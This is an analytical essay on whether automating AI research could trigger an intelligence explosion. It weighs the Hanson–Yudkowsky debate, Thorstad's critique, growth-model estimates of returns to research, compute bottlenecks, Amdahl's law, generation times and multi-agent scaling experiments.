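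They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted to rely on economic concepts tested on many past innovations. Yudkowsky answered that people with essentially unchanged brains had produced all those innovations, so the concepts might fail once the innovators themselves could be redesigned. He claimed only that progress would probably look very fast to humans, and gave no precise rate.

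Hanson challenged Yudkowsky to test even this rough theory against the past. He took it to imply that the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, whereas the three increases seem similar in size. Yudkowsky replied that growth in numbers is a poor measure of better design. If a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but needs 10% more food, it can replace the old kind and still leave fewer wolves. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes his theory harder to test.

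Events have mostly supported Hanson's view of where progress comes from. Today's AI systems come from companies with large staffs and enormous computing budgets, not from a lone programmer who found the secret of intelligence. Their abilities have grown through many separate improvements in chips, data and training methods. Hanson's *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* describes innovation as mostly "many small-grain relatively-independent lumps", which fits this record. But his forecasts of AI itself have done badly. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and in the debate he expected software copies of human brains to arrive before AI that people had designed.

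Small improvements can still accumulate quickly if AI systems produce enough of them. In a passage reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Hanson describes the scenario he is arguing against as a single AI system and a small team whose resources are "tiny on a global scale". His argument has much less force against more recent forecasts, which involve millions of AI researchers at one or more of the world's richest companies.

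Hanson extrapolated from the agricultural and industrial revolutions to a new era in which the world economy might double about once a month, compared with about once every 15 years now. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view as "a gradual affair", like those revolutions, but such growth would be gradual only in the sense that no single project would leave everyone else behind.

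Yudkowsky's point about shares of the work is now easier to test. Engelbart's team could automate little besides the handling of text. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and researchers can measure how much of the remaining work these systems can do and how much they speed up progress. This evidence is a better guide than analogies with wolves, farms or the computer mouse.

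### Unsupported, improbable or impossible?

None of these critics shows that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Thorstad says that his reasons do not make it physically impossible, and Hanson's objection is more about who would benefit from rapid growth than whether it could occur.

Thorstad shows that the two best-known philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion fail to support it. Chalmers assumes that design ability keeps rising in proportion to intelligence, and Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, stays low. Their arguments depend mostly on these assumptions, and neither philosopher gives much evidence for them. But a weak argument can have a true conclusion, and Thorstad's criticism does not automatically apply to later arguments that use different evidence.

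Whether an explosion is improbable is harder to settle. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in the summary of his 2022 working paper, but "undersupported" in the summary of the published version. In the published paper, he still recommends low confidence in the hypothesis and states that its falsity "should be uncontroversial". Whether that stronger view is justified depends heavily on how much growth the hypothesis requires. A low starting probability is reasonable for the claim that machines will soon exceed people in intelligence as much as people exceed mice. It is less obviously reasonable for the claim that AI research might run ten times faster for a year or two, which would already compress many years of progress into months.

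Chalmers held that opponents should say which step fails and that supporters should show that no obstacle will stop the process. Thorstad places the burden of proof on supporters, which is fair when they ask people to believe that an explosion will happen. Taking precautions requires less evidence. Chalmers argued that even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. Thorstad worries about larger commitments, because he believes the hypothesis helped to shift charitable money from global health towards preventing an AI catastrophe.

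## How strong must the feedback be for progress to run away?

Bostrom's formula does not specify how quickly AI research gets harder as it advances. Economists have long measured this for other technologies, and since 2025 several groups have tried to measure it for AI software. Whether progress runs away depends on how many AI researchers each improvement adds and how much extra work the next improvement takes.

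Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary laboratory that has a fixed stock of chips. At first the chips run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers make AI software twice as efficient. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months to write the six, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

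Now suppose that each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes three papers and one and a half months, and the third takes 4.5 papers and just over one month. If this continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both versions, but each doubling also doubles the workforce, so progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

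### The standard model

The usual equation comes from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI, let S be the level of software, meaning the amount of useful work that developers can get from a given amount of compute, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then S grows at a speed of

c × L^λ × S^(1 − β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. It is usually at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly the easy discoveries run out. If β is 1, a tenfold rise in S cuts the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve to a tenth.

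Dividing the speed by S gives the growth rate:

c × L^λ × S^(−β).

While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI systems do all of it on fixed hardware, doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers, so L is proportional to S. The growth rate then varies as

S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ − β).

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Each time S doubles, the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

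| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | the same | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times | 42 months | 20 years |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 7.7 years. In the last case, progress never stops but keeps slowing. In Chan and colleagues' projection, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, which corresponds to a λ − β of about 0.4.

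Researchers can estimate r before AI systems take over the research. If software improves at a steady rate, the growing workforce must offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of S. Therefore r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Estimating r from past data assumes that AI researchers will run out of easy discoveries at the same rate as human researchers.

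### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists studied how research productivity had changed in several industries. They calculated it by dividing each technology's growth rate by the research effort behind it, measured as spending adjusted for the wages of skilled workers. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research.

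Thorstad used its figures on computer chips as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. But falling research productivity shows only that β is greater than zero, not that it is greater than λ, which would prevent an explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, while transistor counts rose three-million-fold, or about 21.5 doublings, which gives an r of about 5. Forethought reports similar values, about 7 for computing hardware historically and 5 for graphics chips since 2006, but says they may be overestimates.

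Chips are a famous example of ideas getting harder to find, yet their returns to research (r) are very high. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimate corresponds to an r of only about one third. Because r differs so much between fields, the general finding that research gets harder cannot settle whether AI progress would run away.

### Estimates for AI software

Forethought collected estimates of r for several kinds of software. Most come from the research group Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with the number of researchers in each field.

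| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a common optimisation method | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reducing the data needed for learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical constraints | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image-recognition figure is the most relevant to leading AI systems. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every nine months, while the number of researchers grew more slowly. The estimate of r is very uncertain, with plausible values from 0.8 to 2.4. Preliminary work by Epoch AI suggested that r is at least as high for language models.

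The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. Eth and Davidson divided a typical improvement of 28% a year by the growth in the number of US programmers and computer-science graduates, about 7% a year, but most of these people do not work on new algorithms.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates, though they didn't measure any of the adjustments. Better prompts and tools multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. New abilities that measures of efficiency miss might double it again. This gave a range of 1 to 4. However, past researchers had more compute every year and could look for methods that worked at untried scales. Researchers with fixed hardware would lose that advantage, so Eth and Davidson lowered the range to 0.5 to 2.

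Different values within the range lead to very different futures. The next table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes one month and that λ is 1.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Improvement after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 13-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 46-fold |
| 1 | the same | 4,096-fold |
| 2 | 0.71 times | infinite after 3.4 months |

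The equation would stop applying before its result became infinite. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches the limit of what a given amount of hardware allows, but they see no reason for that limit to lie just above human level.

Showing that r is below 1 rules out a lasting acceleration but not a large initial jump. With an r of 0.7, software efficiency would improve 46-fold in the first year after automation, and by less each year after that. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, a pace at which a 46-fold improvement takes almost three years. The fast start comes from the assumption that efficiency initially doubles in one month, which depends on how many AI researchers a company can run at once and how good they are.

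### How strong is the loop today?

The standard model describes research without people. At present, doubling the efficiency of software does not double research effort, because people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by multiplying three quantities:

- the returns to research, r;
- the increase in research effort from each gain in AI capability;
- the gain in capability from each increase in efficiency.

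Progress can keep accelerating without more staff or chips if the product is greater than 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Their measure of research effort combines staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. Training efficiency, the staff of the leading companies and the supply of chips have all roughly tripled each year, which gives an r of about 1. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r at 1, progress accelerates only if those 4.5 points double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

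Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has raised productivity so far by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the feedback loop would be a little over half as strong as it needs to be for progress to run away.

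This estimate could be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated the gain, and engineering is only part of research. It could also be too low for the latest models, because it is an average. If the first eight points made research only 25% more productive and the other eight produced the rest of the fourfold gain, each later point would raise productivity by about 15%. The economists think the value of a point has been rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

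The result also depends heavily on r. The yearly tripling of efficiency is a 2024 estimate for the main stage of training. A later estimate for the whole process of building a model is a tenfold gain each year. That would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7% per point, below the 9% figure, which would reverse the conclusion. Another study found a gain of only 2.5-fold a year in the main stage at the largest scale, which would raise the threshold to about 18%. In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft.

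### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which his estimate would correspond to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2.

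The gap between the two estimates is easier to judge in terms of research effort. If r and the link between efficiency and capability stay at Cunningham and colleagues' values, a feedback strength of 0.1 to 0.2 means each index point adds only about 1.5% to 3% to research effort. The 16 points between the two Claude models would then have raised research effort by about 30% to 60%, instead of fourfold. The smaller increase is plausible if most of the time engineers save goes into work that does little to improve models.

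Naam is also doubtful because real research is harder than benchmarks, ideas get harder to find, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he accepts that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noah Smith, the economist who published the essay on his blog, was agnostic because the case rests on so many assumptions.

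The most important caveat is that the strength of the feedback loop may change. Naam asks whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away. An estimate based on the present loop answers this only if automation leaves the loop's strength roughly unchanged, and there are reasons to expect that strength to rise.

Cunningham and colleagues give a formula that shows why. They treat a more capable model as equivalent to more copies of a weaker one, and older data suggest that one index point is worth between 15% and 30% more copies. They multiply this percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems to get the increase in total research effort. If a point is worth 30% more copies and the share is 10%, each point adds 3% to research effort, and the loop is about five times too weak, as in the more favourable half of Naam's range. If the share rises to just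 over half, the loop reaches the threshold without any change in r.

At the lower value of 15%, even a laboratory that spent its whole research budget on running AI systems would barely reach the threshold. Companies also spend heavily on chips for experiments, which could keep the share spent on running AI systems low. It is unclear how well AI labour can replace those experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) got divergent results from two versions of their model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

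Naam's estimate is therefore good evidence that a runaway process has not yet begun. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after automation, because automation is supposed to change the quantity he measures.

### What should go on the axes?

Arguments about diminishing returns, such as the claim that steady progress needs exponentially more resources, often depend on how a chart shows capability and effort. The table shows an invented case in which r is 2 and each doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points to the capabilities index.

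| Cumulative research effort | Software efficiency | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 18 |
| 8 | 64 | 27 |

A chart of points against effort flattens out, because every further nine points take as much research as everything before them. A chart of efficiency against effort bends upwards, and if both its axes show doublings, the line is straight, with a slope of 2. All three charts describe the same progress, which would run away after full automation because r is greater than 1. A flattening curve of benchmark points therefore doesn't show that the feedback is too weak.

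The index can still be the right measure for people who care about what a model can do. If each nine points represents an equal gain in ability, then ability really is getting harder to improve. But the feedback depends on how much research the model can do. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, changing the scale used for capability does not change the strength of the loop. If someone redefined the index so that every gain counted for twice as many points, each point would correspond to half as much research effort, and the product of the two would stay the same.

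The scale does affect whether growth appears to accelerate. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. It grows faster than any exponential, but its logarithm rises only about as fast as the square of the time. Taking the logarithm does not remove a true singularity, because if a quantity becomes infinite at a certain date, so does its logarithm.

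One measure of an AI system's progress can become infinite while another only reaches its maximum. Suppose that a system fails on one task in ten, then on one in 100, then on one in 1,000, and finally never fails. The average number of tasks between failures rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000 and then becomes infinite, while the success rate only rises from 90% to 100%. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Ord warns that it has a similar weakness. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

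Efficiency can be a misleading measure in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI systems keep getting better at optimising algorithms but improve much more slowly at other work. In that case, the standard model would correctly predict runaway growth in efficiency (S), but a forecast of superintelligence based on that prediction would be wrong.

### Feedback that changes strength

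A feedback loop with a strength above 1 today may not stay above 1. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each account for half the compute, and that AI systems can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient reduces the total compute to 55% of its original level, and even making it infinitely efficient reduces the total only to 50%. Overall efficiency might accelerate for a while, but it can never more than double. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". Some methods also have a fixed maximum. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become only twice as fast.

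Other feedback could make the total stronger. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and two other economists, presents a general model of technologies that help to improve one another. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the model represents the links between the technologies as a matrix, or table of numbers. Progress accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the links' combined strength, is greater than 1.

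Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain acceleration separately can sustain it together. Suppose that a 1% improvement in AI software speeds up further progress in software by 0.6% and progress in chips by 0.5%, and that a 1% improvement in chips speeds up progress in chips by 0.6% and in software by 0.5%. Neither technology could keep accelerating alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 0.6% + 0.5% = 1.1%, which is enough, and 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects.

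Money creates further feedback loops. Better AI brings in more revenue, which companies can spend on chips and data to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening at individual companies, although investors still provide most of the money. They expect loops through the wider economy to work more slowly than those within software. These economic loops make a long acceleration more likely, but they give less support to forecasts of an explosion within months.

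### Can growth become infinite?

In the standard model, every tiny improvement immediately speeds up research. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

A singularity requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so generation times must shrink toward zero fast enough that their sum is finite. If every generation takes at least a month, for example, at most 12 can occur in a year. Each makes a finite improvement, so the total is finite no matter how large the improvements are. If generation times do shrink that fast, adding the same amount in each generation is enough to produce a singularity.

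Suppose that the first generation takes 12 months, the second takes half as long, the third a third as long, and so on. The total is

12 + 6 + 4 + 3 + … months,

which grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the second generation takes a quarter as long as the first, the third a ninth as long, and so on, the total is

12 + 3 + 1.33 + 0.75 + … months,

which never exceeds 19.7 months. Infinitely many generations then fit into less than two years.

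Generation time is easily confused with doubling time. If each generation takes six months and AI systems improve twofold in the first, fourfold in the second and sixteenfold in the third, the average doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half. If the pattern continues, the doubling time approaches zero, but each generation still takes six months, so the improvement by any given date is finite.

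Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to come close to zero. Developing a new technology for making chips can take decades, and improving the main stage of training takes months. An AI system can revise the software around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains from such revisions to run out quickly unless the model itself changes. Forethought replies that better methods can also shorten training. A company with a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could use part of it to cut training time to a third and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective compute. Ord accepts that generation times could fall by a large factor but doubts that they could keep falling indefinitely.

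A minimum generation time would prevent infinite growth in the case where the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. Suppose that each generation doubles S and that none can take less than three months. Progress follows the original path for about six years, by which time software is roughly 2,000 times as efficient. In the standard model, S then becomes infinite within 20 months. With the three-month minimum, software improves about a hundredfold in those 20 months and continues to improve 16-fold a year.

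Growth can therefore be extremely fast without approaching infinity at any date. A quantity can also grow doubly exponentially, which means that its growth rate grows exponentially. If S is 2 at the start and squares every year, it reaches 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 over the next four years, but it stays finite in every later year. Ord notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil, despite his close association with the word "singularity", considered this kind of growth more plausible than the infinite kind.

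In the scenario Ord suggests, AI progress is exponential while people do the research. The growth rate then climbs as AI systems take over the research and generation times fall. Once generation times reach their minimum, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, until it approaches some limit and levels off.

Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. A minimum generation time would rule that out but still allow many years' worth of progress in a few months.

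Ord's result also limits what any measurement of the loop can prove. A singularity depends on how the feedback behaves at every level of capability, and measurements cover only the levels that AI has reached so far. A measured strength above 1 is evidence that progress may run away, and a strength below 1 is evidence against it, but later changes in the feedback could reverse either conclusion. Ord recommends tracking generation times as well, and suggests that governments might require AI companies to report them. The risks he has in mind do not depend on research continuing to accelerate. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

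## Would computing power, experiments or organisations hold progress back?

The standard model of the feedback loop includes AI researchers but not the chips they need for experiments. Researchers often can't tell whether an idea for improving AI works until they train a model with it. If a company's AI workforce grew a hundredfold while its stock of chips stayed the same, the company might have a hundred times as many ideas but no more capacity to test them. The AI researchers would also need chips to run on, leaving fewer for experiments.

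Critics use the term "compute bottleneck" for a shortage of chips that more researchers cannot make up for. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, contains an early version of the objection. Its author guesses that human-level AI might multiply the AI research workforce by about 100, but expects these virtual workers to lack the computing power to test all their ideas. The savings from replacing human staff would not pay for many more chips either, because by one estimate staff made up only 18% of the cost of training a leading model.

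### How easily can researchers replace chips?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, σ is the percentage by which a company seeking the same research at the lowest cost will increase its compute per researcher. A company short of one input can largely make do with more of the other if σ is above 1, but it needs both if σ is below 1. If σ is 0, adding researchers without adding compute produces no extra research.

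The usual formula for research effort, if labour L and compute C start out equally important, is

(½ × Lᵃ + ½ × Cᵃ)^(1/a), where a = 1 − 1/σ.

If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C. The table shows how much research effort grows if labour increases and compute stays fixed.

| Increase in labour | Research effort if σ = 2 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
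| 100 times | 30 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 10,000 times | 2,550 times | 100 times | 1.9998 times |

In the last column, even an infinite number of researchers could not do more than double the research effort.

Whitfill and Wu worked out what this means for a software-only explosion. If σ is above 1, progress runs away if the returns to research, r, exceed 1, as in the standard model. If σ equals 1, r has to be higher, and must exceed 2 if compute and labour are equally important. If σ is below 1, progress runs away only if discoveries get *easier* as software improves. If discoveries did get easier, a constant human staff could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

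### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from figures on staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The 27 observations, each for one company in one year, cover 2014 to 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate of σ is based on how strongly they responded to the change in prices.

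The baseline model, which counts all the compute a company uses for research, gives a σ of 2.58. This means that if wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses about six times as much compute per researcher. On this estimate, labour and compute replace each other easily, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

The alternative model counts experiments nearly as large as the training of a leading AI model. These experiments became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. If the price of a calculation halves but leading AI models need ten times as many calculations, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Companies may therefore have bought more compute because each experiment needed more of it, not because compute could replace people's work. The estimate of σ under this alternative is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the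 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data cannot show which model is right. AI companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, so the number of full-size experiments a company can run never changes in their data, even though the alternative model is meant to measure how companies adjust that number. They acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

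The baseline estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a margin of error that includes values below 1. Another way of calculating the price of compute lowers it to 0.89, which would make compute a bottleneck, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar.

Even perfect data from these years might not answer the question. Between 2014 and 2024 compute became plentiful while skilled people remained scarce, the reverse of what would happen in a software-only explosion. Whitfill and Wu's formula uses the same σ for both situations, however extreme the shortage. Taken literally, a σ of 2.58 implies that enough researchers could improve AI without any computers for experiments. That can't be true, so extra labour must stop being a good substitute for compute at some point. The data do not show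 whether this would happen after a threefold increase in labour or a thousandfold one.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour. It mentions that compute for experiments could limit progress, but leaves a full account of this limit to future research.

### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that three kinds of friction will keep AI progress closer to linear than exponential. He still accepts that AI models are becoming central to AI development, and he expects 2026 to "feel like a huge step".

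One objection is that the research AI systems can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error in predicting unfamiliar text, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from the last 1% to 3% of performance, which developers have to gain without damaging the model's other abilities. He remembers similar excitement about AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate model design, which never changed how he worked.

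Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some researchers can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. He expects AI systems that manage other agents to run into the same problem soon. The agents tend to come up with similar solutions because they are so alike.

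The third friction is company politics. Teams compete for chips, and executives decide which projects get them. Lambert doubts that a company would let AI systems experiment in isolation with billions of dollars' worth of computing power. He considers this friction minor on its own.

Full automation would remove some of this friction. If people no longer supervise the agents, the number of tasks a person can think of stops mattering, and as AI systems earn executives' trust, executives may give them more chips. The agents' similarity is a more lasting problem, because adding copies doesn't reduce it.

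Lambert also appeals to a "complexity brake", an idea that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen put forward in 2011 to criticise Ray Kurzweil's forecast that technological progress would keep accelerating. Allen argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. Kurzweil replied that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as Allen supposed, because it has to fit into the genome, which takes up only about 50 million bytes after compression. He concluded that much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. He also argued that software was improving quickly, and gave the example of a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors made the solution about 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms made it about 43,000 times faster again.

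Kurzweil's point about the genome implies that the basic design of an intelligent system need not be very complicated, but a simple design can still be hard to find. AI developers have since avoided much of the difficulty Allen described, because they can train capable models without understanding how those models work. Lambert worries about a different kind of complexity. To build a leading model, developers have to get more and more steps right together, and he expects this to offset much of the gain from AI systems getting better at each step.

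### Amdahl's law

Lambert illustrates the effect of a slow step with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a fraction f of a job cannot go any faster, and the rest goes k times as fast, then the whole job goes

1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

times as fast. Take a research project that lasts 100 days, ten of which the researchers spend waiting for a training run that they cannot shorten. If AI makes the other 90 days' work ten times as fast, that work takes nine days and the project takes 19, so it goes about 5.3 times as fast. If AI makes the work 100 times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if the work takes no time at all, the project still takes ten days. A step that makes up 10% of the work therefore limits the whole gain to a factor of 10.

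The step that limits progress need not involve computers. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives taste, creativity and bureaucracy as examples of what might remain when AI has automated 95% of the process. By Amdahl's law, the remaining 5% would limit the overall speedup to a factor of 20. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a similar limit today. He said that a model can write far more code than a person, but its user is not 100 times as productive because the model's weaknesses and poorer judgement still slow the work.

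Amdahl's law rules out unlimited speed, but many people would still call a tenfold acceleration an explosion. Research could double its speed unless at least half of the work could not be sped up at all.

The law also assumes that the job stays the same. If programming and analysis took almost no time, researchers would have a strong reason to redesign their projects around shorter training runs. They could work on something else during a run, if they had the chips for it. But the slow part could also grow, for example if the next improvements showed up only in longer runs.

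Some forecasters already allow for such obstacles. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports a March 2025 estimate by Forethought's Tom Davidson. After accounting for constraints, he thought the most likely result was three years of AI progress in one year, but that ten years of progress in one was possible.

### Do a million agents add up to a superintelligence?

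In the same discussion as Schulman, Charlie O'Neill said many people expect that once an AI system is even 0.1% better at AI research than every human, developers can run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies, and that having so many copies will outweigh every other bottleneck.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, disputes this. He argues that adding agents can solve many problems sooner but does much less to make harder problems solvable, and that the gains may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents become much better at dividing up such work. He also cites figures from OpenAI, where AI token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold.

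The OpenAI figures are consistent with a bottleneck but do not prove that one exists. If chips limit how many experiments a company can run, the company would use extra AI labour to choose and design its experiments better, and the number of experiments would not reflect that improvement.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested how much adding agents helps. They gave a fairly small language model 12 long tasks, such as writing fast code for chips and turning a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and a program scored the results. When the agents worked separately and only the best result counted, 50 agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 achieved.

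The reason is partly statistical. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of N separate attempts is on average about

mean + standard deviation × √(2 ln N).

The square root is about 3 for 100 attempts and 6.4 for a billion, so making ten million times as many attempts only about doubles the advantage over a single average attempt.

On four tasks, Wang and colleagues put all the agents into one large team, whose members could read one another's notes in a shared forum. Teams of 100 did worse than teams of 64 on these tasks. Dividing 100 agents into ten teams of ten, and keeping the best team's result, beat the single large team on all four, by 8% to 30%. On the proof task, the best of the ten teams scored 55 points out of 100, while the best of 100 separate agents scored 19. Teams generally did worse when one agent assigned the work.

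Small teams of AI agents can also solve problems that their members cannot solve alone. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, had copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 play the games in ARC-AGI-3. Five agents that shared their findings solved as many games as 33 agents working separately. In one game, all 64 attempts by single agents failed, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. The researchers also asked teams of four copies of a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The best team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best known human solution and 3,160 for the best by a single agent.

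These results count against Naam's claim that greater numbers add speed but little intelligence, but only under certain conditions. Park and colleagues found that communication helped when the agents had enough computing power and could check which solutions were better. With little computing power, agents working separately did better. On a set of programming tasks where agents could not reliably rank unfinished solutions, two agents working together did no better than two working apart. Park and colleagues also warn that the benefit may shrink in teams of more than five.

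Large groups of AI agents with little organisation have done worse. Li, Li and colleagues studied MoltBook, a platform with more than two million AI agents, to see whether collective intelligence would emerge by itself. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *2 Million AI Agents, No Collective Intelligence*, the agents together did not outperform a single leading model on complex reasoning tasks. But nobody had organised them into a research institute, so the result is weak evidence of what two million well-organised agents could do.

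Mathematics is a more favourable case for using many AI copies. In his introduction to Naam's article, Noah Smith notes that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. When one success is enough and a computer can recognise it, as with a proof, many attempts can help far more than the bell-curve formula suggests. Extra copies help much less if they all make the same mistake, or if each idea needs its own large experiment.

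Naam is therefore right that a million agents are not a million times as useful as one. His extrapolation from about 100 agents to a billion is much weaker, because small changes in how agents work together already make a large difference. Even if extra agents add only speed, they could still accelerate whatever part of AI research one agent could eventually do alone.

### Getting around a shortage of experiments

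People who doubt that computing power will be a bottleneck argue that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they can rule out bad ideas by reasoning, design each test to answer several questions, and stop failing runs early. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 ideas a month and one idea in 50 is worth adopting. It finds two improvements a month. If its AI systems get better at choosing ideas, so that one in five of those tested is good, it finds 20 with the same chips. This gain is limited, however. Once every idea tested is good, the laboratory finds 100 improvements a month, and it can progress faster only by running more tests or by having ideas that each bring a larger improvement.

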